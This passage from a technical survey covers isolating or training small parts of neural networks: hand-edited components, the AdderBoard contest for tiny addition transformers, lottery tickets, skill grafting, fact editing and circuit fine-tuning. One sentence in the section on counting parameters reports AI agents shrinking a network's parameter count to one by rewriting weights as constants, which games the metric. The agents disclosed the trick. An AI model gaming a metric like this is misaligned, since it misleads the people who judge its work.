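With enough examples, ordinary training beat the hand edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say that theirs was the first editing technique they tried, and that a better write vector might interfere less with the one layer that follows. They also say they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few components dedicated to it, so the result may not be typical. They see more promise for hand editing where labelled examples are scarce. In this test, LoRA's examples also came from the decomposition, because the researchers found them by looking for tokens where the chosen component was needed.

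The researchers made the hand edit without training, by calculating the new write vector from what they knew about the component. The LoRAs were trained, but they added new weights to the whole matrix and did not adjust the component that the decomposition had found. Nobody has yet shown that training such a component by itself works, or that it takes less compute than training the model in the usual way.

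Bushnaq and colleagues propose, for future work, fixing either the read or the write vector of a LoRA to match a known component and training the other. For the emoticon component, keeping the read vector would leave only the 768 numbers of the write vector to train. Each example would still have to run through the whole model.

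## Addition in networks of a few dozen weights

If a function is already known, researchers can build or train a small network to compute only that function, instead of looking for it in a large network. For addition, a few dozen weights can be enough.

School addition has three parts. Digit alignment pairs the digits that belong to the same column, the per-digit sum adds each pair, and carrying passes a 1 to the next column when a column reaches 10. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i, counting from the right, and let cᵢ be the incoming carry. The answer's digit is

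oᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10,

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. The next carry is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. Carrying is the hard part because one carry can run through many columns. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the first column changes every other digit.

### A contest for the smallest adder

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for the smallest transformer that could learn to add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers), and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then opened the task to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard.

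An AdderBoard entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It needs at least one attention layer and must write its answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding code may not do any of the adding. AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately. Trained networks must get their weights from a general-purpose learning method, while designers calculate the weights of hand-coded networks themselves.

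In the April 2026 list of records, the smallest hand-coded network had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, both with 100% accuracy. Smaller networks have appeared outside the list. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right, but the list included only an earlier version with 67. Claude, the AI model, is credited as an author. On the project's code page, Zarechnev (user name evindor) calls the write-up "not a real scientific paper".

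The smallest hand-coded network has five parameters and appears in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a preprint from October. An AI agent designed it from the contest's rules in eight minutes for $1.05. It got every test sum right in three runs of AdderBoard's checking program, and Ganesan has submitted it to the contest.

### One sum through one layer

Ganesan's network has a single layer with two attention heads. It reads both numbers units first, with a zero after each, and writes the answer in the same order, so digits from the same column are always 11 tokens apart. The network marks positions with a wave that repeats every 11 tokens. All the digits in a column therefore get the same position signal, which aligns them.

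Head A attends to the column that the network is about to fill. It averages the two digits there, and multiplying by 2 gives their sum. Head B attends to the previous column, which by now also contains a digit of the answer. It supplies (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of the two input digits in that column and o is the answer digit.

The difference s − o shows whether the previous column produced a carry. It is 10 or 9 if there was a carry, and 0 or −1 if there was not. The network adds a carry if the difference is above 4.5. Each possible digit k then gets the score

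cos(2π(a + b + carry − k)/10),

which is highest when k is the last digit of the total. The table follows 586 + 417 = 1003 through the network.

| Column | s − o in the previous column | Carry | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 6 + 7 + 0 = 13 | 3 |
| Tens | 13 − 3 = 10 | 1 | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
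| Ten thousands | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

For the units column, the two zeros after the numbers serve as the "previous column". The units total 13, so the digit 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.81. In the tens column, 8 + 1 is 9, but the network wrote 0, so a carry must have come in from the units and another must have gone out to the hundreds. A chain of carries of any length works the same way, because each answer digit shows whether the next column receives a carry.

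The five parameters are the angle that represents one unit, the multiplier of 2, the carry threshold, and two numbers that set how sharply the attention and the threshold operate.

*Position Coupling* (2024) contains a larger one-layer construction that similarly uses one head to add the digits without carries and another to prepare the carries. The network in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* instead holds the whole sum as one number. Its attention falls by a factor of ten with each step, which multiplies the digits by powers of ten. The network then repeatedly writes the largest digit that does not exceed the amount left. This requires double-precision arithmetic, since ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven digits.

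### What the totals leave out

AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and it does not count fixed position codes. The count therefore excludes Ganesan's 11-hour clock, although the network could not align digits without it. The cosine scores and the carry gate are also part of the architecture, so much of what the network needs to add numbers is outside the five parameters.

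The same rules lower the parameter count of the 57-parameter network. It uses one matrix of ten numbers for three purposes, but the matrix is counted once. Zarechnev and Claude also exclude ten numbers that stay fixed during training, four of which describe the position code. An earlier version with 74 parameters had learned similar values for some of these fixed numbers, so they partly reflect earlier training.

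The rule for counting parameters can affect the total more than the network's design does. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* counts 95 parameters in one version of its network if every nonzero number counts, and 36 without the identity matrices, which pass their input through unchanged. Leaving out embeddings as well, and changing how the heads find positions, could bring the total to about 12. In their next session, Ganesan's agents got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting four weights as constants in the code. They disclosed the trick, and a stricter count restored the total to five.

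A separate contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, partly closes this gap by counting frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, but it still counts each shared weight only once.

An entry can also pass the 99% bar without having learned to carry over long distances, because long chains of carries are rare in random sums. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, sketches an adder that considers only the current column and the two before it. It goes wrong when a carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9, and Liu estimates its accuracy at 99.5%. That figure is right for single digits, but AdderBoard requires the whole answer to be correct. A ten-digit sum has eight places where this error can occur, so 3 to 4% of answers would be wrong and the adder would fail. Considering one more column would raise its accuracy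 to about 99.7%, enough to pass.

### What training can find

A hand-coded network proves that an architecture can represent addition, but training may still fail to find the right weights. Zarechnev and Claude call this difference a "discoverability gap" and calculate it as 1.43, the ratio of their trained network's 57 parameters to the about 40 in a hand-coded network. The ratio would be 5.7 if compared with the April record of 10 parameters, and 11.4 if compared with Ganesan's network. These ratios are only a rough guide because the networks differ in architecture and in how their parameters are counted.

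One reason hand-coded networks can be smaller than trained ones is that they can use extreme values that training handles badly. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* expresses doubt that a transformer could learn the hand-coded design, partly because its very large output scores would make training unstable. Liu calculated that about ten parameters should be enough by hand, but the network he trained used 181. He found it hard to get training to produce weights in the proportions 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and some neurons can get stuck at zero. His network is not a standard transformer, because it replaces attention with fixed weighted sums over neighbouring positions.

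Carries are also hard to learn, because a wrong final digit does not show which earlier column caused the mistake, and random examples contain few long chains of carries. Zarechnev and Claude therefore used a curriculum, changing the mix of training examples over time. They began with small numbers and made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries. For the 57-parameter network, they then lowered this share steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000.

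The previous schedule removed the carry examples whenever accuracy rose. Accuracy then fell, the schedule restored the examples, and the cycle repeated. With that schedule and a carry share of 30%, about one in ten training runs of a 75-parameter network succeeded. With the new schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter network succeeded. Three runs is a small sample, and because the carry share also changed, the comparison does not show which change mattered more.

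The successful runs show grokking, in which a network first memorises parts of the task and then suddenly generalises. The networks get almost every whole answer wrong for thousands of steps, then their accuracy jumps to over 90%. In the 57-parameter network, the jump came at around step 44,000 of 60,000, and the whole run took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

AdderBoard's notes mention a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, but later trained entries overcame this early limit with far fewer.

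According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*, a two-layer model that had failed completely at multiplication under standard training reached 99% accuracy when researchers also trained it to predict the running sum at each step. These sums give the model intermediate results that the final answer doesn't show, but only someone who knows the method can provide them.

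### How trained networks add

Trained networks do not always use the school method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, where only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts. Each number was a single token, so there were no columns or carries. The network represented each number as points on circles and combined them using the identity

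cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

together with the matching identity for the sine. Here w is a multiple of 2π/113. The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at the right remainder.

This is the same kind of score that Ganesan's network uses for one column, with 113 in place of 10. The trained network needs several values of w, because with w = 2π/113 the numbers next to the right answer score 0.998. Ganesan's network avoids the multiplications by storing each digit as an angle, so it can add digits by adding their angles.

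Small transformers that learn ordinary addition tend to split it into the familiar steps of adding digits and carrying. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that two-layer models add the digits mostly in the first layer, and that a single head in the second layer determines whether a column needs a carry. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) found that in a one-layer model for five-digit numbers, a middle digit of the answer depends on its own column and the two to its right. Like Liu's sketch, this rule cannot handle longer chains of carries.

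*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives stronger causal evidence. When the researchers switched only the deciding carry, the affected answer digit changed and no others did, while control switches had no such effect. The carry signal is therefore specific, but several heads deliver it redundantly, so no single component is necessary. Csordás and colleagues had found weight masks for addition but had not identified these steps.

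Large language models have an additional problem because they write the leading digit first, before working out the columns that might carry into it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested the open model Mistral-7B and three models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Their accuracy matched the predictions of a simple rule that checks only one column ahead for a carry.

With two numbers, this rule is uncertain only when the next column sums to 9, which happens in 10% of random columns. With k numbers, the incoming carry ranges from 0 to k − 1, and the uncertain share rises to (k − 1)/10, or 20% for three numbers and 60% for seven. This explains why the models struggle to add several numbers at once. The researchers also found a circuit that brings information about the next column's carry to the digit being written, and targeted interventions confirmed that it influences the output. This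 is evidence for a carry mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism could add by itself.

Such evidence is easy to misread. *MIB* (2025) describes an experiment on two-digit sums in a Llama model in which researchers seemed to find the carry in the middle layers. They had probably found the tens digit of the answer, because changing the carry in the test examples always changed that digit too.

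### From networks to code

If a trained network performs a simple function, a few lines of ordinary code should be able to replace it. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, converted each network's internal states into whole numbers, and searched for formulas that linked one state to the next. This technique produced correct Python programs for 32 of the tasks. The program for adding binary numbers used the method taught in school, with one variable holding the carry.

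A program like this isolates the function most completely, because the function no longer needs any weights. But the networks were small, and each had learned only one task. Applying the method to a language model would first require separating the addition from the model's other computations.

*ALTA* (2024) compiles programs into transformers. Its addition program needs six attention heads and an MLP with at least 884 neurons. This makes it far larger than the AdderBoard networks, whose designers could exploit the regularities of addition instead of relying on a general compiler.

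Building or training these adders required complete knowledge of addition. Their designers could generate unlimited correct examples, line up the columns in advance and supply extra carries where training needed them. One trained AdderBoard entry, with 275 parameters, is a compressed version of a 311-parameter adder, but none of the record networks took its weights from a language model. Like Gao and Gao's hand-built retrieval network, these adders prove that a small mechanism is enough for the task, but they don't prove that a language model contains the same one. Training an adder directly takes so little computation that extraction could hardly compete. However, the five minutes of computation do not include nine research sessions of redesign. Exact answers and known steps guided those sessions, and neither would be available for a function that nobody can write down.

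## Training only a selected subset of the weights

For a function that nobody can write down, any saving would have to come from training one part of a larger network and deleting or freezing the rest.

### Winning tickets

Pruning can often remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without lowering its accuracy. Training the smaller network from the start would take less computation, but pruned networks that start from new random weights usually learn more slowly and end up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) argued that the starting values explain this difference. They hypothesized that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original values, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

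They find tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights with the smallest absolute values, for example 20% of them.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

Suppose four weights start at 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and training moves them to 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.8. Deleting half of them leaves the first and the last, which are then reset to their starting values, 0.3 and −0.1. Training therefore determines only which weights the ticket includes.

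Frankle and Carbin tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6% left, it fell back to the same level. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with 4.3 million weights learned up to 3.5 times as fast after pruning, and its accuracy rose by up to 3.4 percentage points.

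As a control, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" kept the mask but drew new starting values for the remaining weights. With 21% of the weights left, the digit network took about 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation error as it did with the original values, and its accuracy was half a point lower. When trained from their original values, the kept weights moved further than the others did, so those values were not already close to the final ones.

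The results were weaker in deeper networks. Another team had found that VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, could lose up to 80% of them and still train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, and found that the original values mattered only under heavier pruning. At the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, their method found no tickets in VGG-19 unless the rate started low and rose gradually. In ResNet-18, gradually raising the rate to its usual value did not help either.

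Later researchers therefore used rewinding, which resets the weights to their values at an early training step instead of the very beginning. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) connects rewinding's success to stability. Rewinding works from the point where two copies of the sparse network, trained on the same data in different random orders, would reach solutions that can be averaged without raising the error. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a variant that keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule, so the small network no longer learns the task from the start.

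A winning ticket is also a smaller version of the whole network, rather than a module like those in the earlier cases. The digit ticket, for example, learns to recognise all ten digits.

### The cost of finding a ticket

At 20% per round, reaching 3.5% of the weights takes 15 rounds, each with its own training run. If the computation fell in proportion to the weights, the search would cost

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ... + 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.8

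times as much as training the full network once. In practice it costs closer to 15 times as much, because scattered zeros save little on graphics processors. Frankle and Carbin did not try larger datasets such as ImageNet for this reason. Pruning everything in one round needs only one full training run, but it finds larger tickets, and by then the researcher already has a trained network. The saving is real only if many later training runs can reuse the same ticket.

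Early-bird tickets avoid most of this computation. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) explains that the method trains the full network for a few epochs (passes through the data) and keeps checking which parts pruning would delete. Once those parts barely change between checks, it prunes the network and trains only what is left. *OrthoReg* (2020) puts this point at about 10% of the usual number of epochs. If the remaining network needs half as much computation per step, the total is about 10% + 50% = 60% of the computation needed to train the full network.

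*Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports similar savings, with early-bird tickets reducing training time by about 47%, or by 53.5% with less precise arithmetic. Iterative pruning took a long time whatever the size of the ticket. For adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs and is unusually slow, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) reports speedups of 7 to 13 times. However, that method starts from pretrained models, and robustness drops sharply if it prunes too much. *OrthoReg* likewise warns that pruning 75% of a network this early removes important connections. Early-bird tickets can therefore speed up the training of a whole network, but they are still far larger than a simple sub-function should need.

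Pruning before any training would save the most computation. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four ways to do it. All four beat random pruning, but none matched the accuracy of pruning after training. Randomly shuffling the deletions within each layer preserved or improved accuracy, so the methods were useful for choosing how many weights to delete in each layer, but not which ones. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems.

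### Grafting a skill onto a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on one particular task. It usually changes every weight a little, so the new skill could be anywhere. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the changes that matter by copying a few of them back into the original model:

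grafted weight = pretrained weight + m × (fine-tuned weight − pretrained weight).

The mask value m is 0 or 1. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.43, the grafted model uses 0.43 if m is 1 and 0.40 if m is 0. The masks in the arithmetic experiments would instead have set the weight to zero if m was 0.

To find the mask, Panigrahi and colleagues start with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, then train for 100 steps, adding and removing weights to lower the error on the task. For RoBERTa-base, a language model, they needed fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total. Grafting kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on all 12 tasks with the larger of two training sets, but fell slightly short of that on three of 13 tasks with the smaller set.

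They also returned to the pretrained model and trained only the weights in the mask. The table compares the accuracies, in per cent, with those of BitFit, which trains only a network's biases (the constants its layers add).

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Graft | Masked weights trained alone | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Topic of a news story | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
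| Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |

So the selected weights can learn the task alone, at least while the rest of the model stays in place. The grafted models were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. On the question task, calibration error fell from 10.2% to 1.0%.

But finding the mask requires a fully fine-tuned model, so training the masked weights afterwards saves nothing. BitFit, which trains only the biases, trains ten times as many weights but needs no search, and it did slightly better on all three tasks. However, copying just the biases from the fully fine-tuned model into the original model did not work. A model can apparently learn a skill through its biases when only they are trained, although ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill in other weights.

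The training method also affects whether a small graft exists. Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts after fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they found them only when they added a penalty on how far the weights moved.

Grafting the selected changes onto the pretrained model is enough to give it the skill, but the selected weights cannot perform the skill by themselves. When the researchers set the other weights to zero, the model failed without retraining, even with a mask that kept 90% of it. Models that learned several tasks together provide some evidence that the selected changes are specific to their task. The masks for different tasks overlapped little, though more when the tasks were similar. Grafting the changes for some of the tasks helped mainly with those tasks and related ones.

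### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J knows to test the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the network stores it.

They located each fact by causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had developed. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the probability returns:

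tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy).

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. A layer with a large effect carries much of the information needed for the answer.

To change a fact, they used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing showed where to edit, this score should have been highest at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

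At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the layer ROME changed explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason could be that ROME's scores vary too little for tracing to predict much. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues partly address this by testing three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely resembles the tracing procedure.

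Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to. An edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute. They do not consider this a full explanation, because later layers depend on suitable information from earlier ones.

The experiments covered only short factual prompts and whole layers, so a more precise location might still help. Causal tracing also finds where information is present in the activations, which may not be where the weights produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the intended behaviour by editing an emoticon component by hand, but this did not show that the component was the best place for the edit, which would require comparing the same training in different places.

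### Fine-tuning only the circuit

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, starting with a Llama model with about 1.2 billion weights that could already judge whether an Indonesian sentence is positive, negative or neutral. They then trained it on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages, including Javanese and Acehnese.

To find the circuit, they split each attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current sentence. They kept the heads whose deviation pushed the model towards the correct label, then traced back to the heads that fed into them. After pruning, about 63 of the 512 heads remained. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, while ablating the same number of random heads from outside the circuit lowered it by 14%.

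They then trained only the circuit's heads and the layer-normalisation weights. As controls, they trained equal numbers of other heads in the same way. The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four languages and all training sizes.

| What was trained | Share of weights | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotions | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
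| Circuit | 2.36% | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 2.36% | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| LoRA | 0.07% | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Everything | 100% | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Full fine-tuning did best on the new languages but ruined the model's performance on other tasks. Training only a small part of the network prevented most of this damage. Choosing the circuit as that part added less than a point on the new languages, and random heads kept slightly more of the Indonesian ability. The circuit's clearest advantage was on emotions and topics, where it scored about four to five points higher.

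In a model with 3.2 billion weights, the circuit had no consistent advantage over the random heads. Both scored 58.7% on the new languages. The circuit did better on emotions, by 36.8% to 33.5%, and the random heads did better on topics, by 70.3% to 68.5%. Ablating the random heads in this model lowered Indonesian accuracy by only 4%, compared with 54% for the circuit. Heads that the model hardly used for a task could therefore learn it about as well as the heads it depended on.

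Nur'aini and colleagues call this recruitment, because the training uses spare capacity instead of editing an existing mechanism. Earlier work makes recruitment less surprising. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that adjusting a model along relatively few directions is enough to teach it a new task. Many different subsets of the weights may provide such directions.

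Training the circuit on sentiment raised accuracy on the unrelated task of topic classification from 51.3% to 69.3%, which is further evidence that the circuit is not a module for sentiment. The model probably learned to answer with one of the listed labels, which helps with any classification task.

The comparison with LoRA is less informative because Nur'aini and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all methods, without tuning them for each one. LoRA trained 1/34 as many weights as the circuit method and hardly moved from the starting model, so it may have needed a higher learning rate.

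LoRA did better when compared with training a different kind of circuit, though the results varied greatly between models. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause its mistakes. They used a mask to select a small set of individual rows of the MLP matrices whose removal corrects wrong answers without spoiling right ones. They first trained the mask on corrected answers, then refined it by sampling several answers from the masked model and rewarding the better ones. Finally, they restored the removed rows and trained only those.

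Training only the roughly 1.5% of rows selected for school mathematics problems in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for LoRA. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same method raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, while LoRA lowered it to 50%. Llama's average accuracy on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 61.2% with this method and to 56.6% with LoRA. LoRA's 23-point drop on the task it was used to train suggests that its settings were poor for Llama.

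Removing the selected rows, before any further training, corrected 50.5% of the problems in the repair set for Qwen, nearly all of which the model had previously got wrong. Training the rows raised this only to 53.5%. Liu and colleagues also removed random sets of rows of the same size, which corrected few mistakes. This supports the claim that the selected rows contribute to the errors. But because they never trained the random rows, the comparison does not show that training them would have worked worse, and the results from Nur'aini and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would have.

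Other researchers use circuits to decide where to place LoRA's additions. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports better accuracy with fewer trained parameters on five mathematical tasks. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) selects layers by ablating them in the original model, and reports beating LoRA applied to all layers with 70% fewer trained parameters across 11 reasoning tasks. This shows that fewer layers can be enough, but randomly chosen layers might sometimes beat LoRA applied to all layers too. The important layers for different tasks overlapped by only 39.5%, so a fixed choice would not suit every task.

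A circuit found before fine-tuning can also be the wrong one to train, because it can lack mechanisms that the model develops only as it learns the task, according to *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026). The paper proposes fine-tuning briefly on a little data, extrapolating the weight changes, and looking for the circuit in the extrapolated model. With 1% of the data for indirect object identification, the circuit predicted for Mistral-7B matched the fully fine-tuned model's circuit better when the brief fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly.

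### Why training 2% of the weights does not cost 2%

Training a weight matrix W takes three multiplications of about the same size. In the forward pass, the network multiplies the input h by W to get the output. In the backward pass, it starts from g, the gradient at the output, and computes gWᵀ, which the earlier layers need, and hᵀg, which determines how W should change. Freezing W removes only the last of these. Leaving out smaller operations, such as comparing queries with keys, the cost relative to full training is about

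(1 + b + f) / 3,

where b is the share of the network that the backward pass still has to cross and f is the share of the weights that train.

If the selected weights make up 2.36% of the network and start in its first layer, b is 1 and training takes 67% of the compute needed for full training. If they all lie in the last quarter of the layers, the backward pass can stop there, and training takes about 42%. The figure never falls below a third, because every example still needs a complete forward pass.

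Even these savings require software that skips the unwanted gradients. Nur'aini and colleagues instead compute the gradients of unselected heads and then discard them by masking. Scattered individual weights, like those in a graft, are even harder to handle separately. Training fewer weights reduces memory much more than computation. AdamW stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains, so training 29 million weights instead of 1.2 billion can cut the extra numbers from about 2.5 billion to 58 million. A graft also takes little storage, since each new task adds only a few thousand changed values to one shared model.

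When the selected weights are spread over all layers, finding the circuit must take less than a third of the computation of full fine-tuning for the method to save computation overall. *IFCLoRA* (2026) notes that extracting a full circuit often takes a lot of computation. Nur'aini and colleagues' search also needed more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. To prune their circuit, they tested removing one head at a time, measuring accuracy once with only the remaining circuit active and once with that circuit ablated. If each measurement used 100 sentences, checking just the 63 heads they kept took 12,600 forward passes. Fully fine-tuning the model for all four languages and all four training sizes would take about as much computation as 15,000 forward passes, and freezing could save at most 5,000 of those.

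## Small networks for parity, digits and Python code

Comparing the resources needed for extraction and for direct training makes sense only if direct training works. It did for addition, with extra carry examples. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Michaud and colleagues studied a task where direct training can fail. They also tried extracting a skill from a network that had learned a broader range of tasks. One motive is efficiency, since a coding assistant doesn't need most of what a general model has learned. Another is safety, since a narrow system may have fewer dangerous abilities.

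### A parity task with switches

The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity task, a network receives a long string of random bits and must output the parity of a few of them, but nothing in the input indicates which ones.

Michaud and colleagues introduced a version called compositional multitask sparse parity. The input has m control bits followed by n task bits. Each control bit switches on one subtask, and each subtask has its own fixed set of k task bits that doesn't overlap with the others. The correct answer is the parity of the task bits for all the subtasks that are switched on. An example is called atomic if one subtask is switched on and composite if several are.

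Suppose there are three subtasks, A, B and C, with three task bits each. The control bits are 101, so A and C are on, and the task bits are 110010010.

| Subtask | Positions it uses | Bits there | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (on) | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| B (off) | 2, 6, 9 | 1, 0, 0 | does not count |
| C (on) | 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The six relevant bits contain three ones, so the answer is 1. The task is compositional because there is a shortcut to the same answer, which is to take the parity of the two smaller parities, 0 and 1.

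### Learning a skill with and without its parts

The main experiment used four subtasks of four bits each, hidden among 64 task bits. The target skill was the composite of all four, the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on equal shares of the four subtasks and the composite task. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically in no more than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion samples, even though they saw up to five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mixture.

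There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. These counts give some idea of the difficulty, although the training algorithm never goes through the sets one by one. Someone who knew that the answer was a parity could treat each sample as an equation and find the 16 bits from fewer than 100 samples.

Training by small adjustments has a different problem with parity. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than guessing, because the missing bit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it the same. Early in training, the error therefore contains almost no information about which bits matter. This information is much easier to pick up with four bits.

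Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities from the atomic samples and the second layer combines them, so the composite task becomes a parity of four values instead of 16. As evidence, they report that networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly on the same mixture, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening the single layer to match the deeper network's number of weights did not help, and 16 of 40 succeeded.

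But even the networks with one hidden layer, which had no second hidden layer in which to combine the parts, did much better on the mixture than any network did on the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that broad training must also help in some other way.

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar effect in transformers. On its parity task, training on progressively harder versions needed about 200 samples, compared with about a million for training directly on the full problem.

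A large effect is to be expected on these tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their own "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks have effects as strong. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

### How often the parts appear

Broad training data does not guarantee that a network will build a skill from its parts. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the parity experiments and derive a rough rule for the order in which a network learns things:

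time to learn a function ∝ difficulty / share of examples that need it.

How hard a function is to learn depends on what the network can already compute. For example, x⁸ is hard to learn directly but easier for a network that can square numbers, because squaring x three times gives x⁸.

In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, mixing in the atomic tasks lowers the composite task's share of training from 1 to 1/5. Under the rule, this alone would make the composite task take five times as long to learn. The mixture therefore saves time only if knowing the small parities makes the composite task more than five times easier, with some margin for the time spent learning them. The reduction in difficulty is evidently much larger than that for a 16-bit parity, but it might not be for an easier skill.

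Minniti and colleagues tested how the frequency of training examples affects learning, using pairs of tasks in which a "child" task combines the output of a "parent" task with a small parity of its own. When examples of the child were 1.1 times as common as examples of the parent, the networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent. Since the functions were the same in both cases, the frequencies in the training data can determine whether a shared part forms.

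Large language models seem to learn in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights during training, and found that they mostly learned composite tasks after the simpler tasks that make them up. Harder tasks would tend to come later anyway, so this does not show that the models needed the simpler ones. Testing whether they did would require removing the simpler tasks from the training data, as Michaud and colleagues did with parity.

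### Choosing what to delete

If a skill needs broad training, one has to train the broad network first and then remove the rest. Michaud and colleagues delete weights in groups. For a neuron, the group is its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. The ablation score of a group is

s = |average of (error of the full network − error without the group)|,

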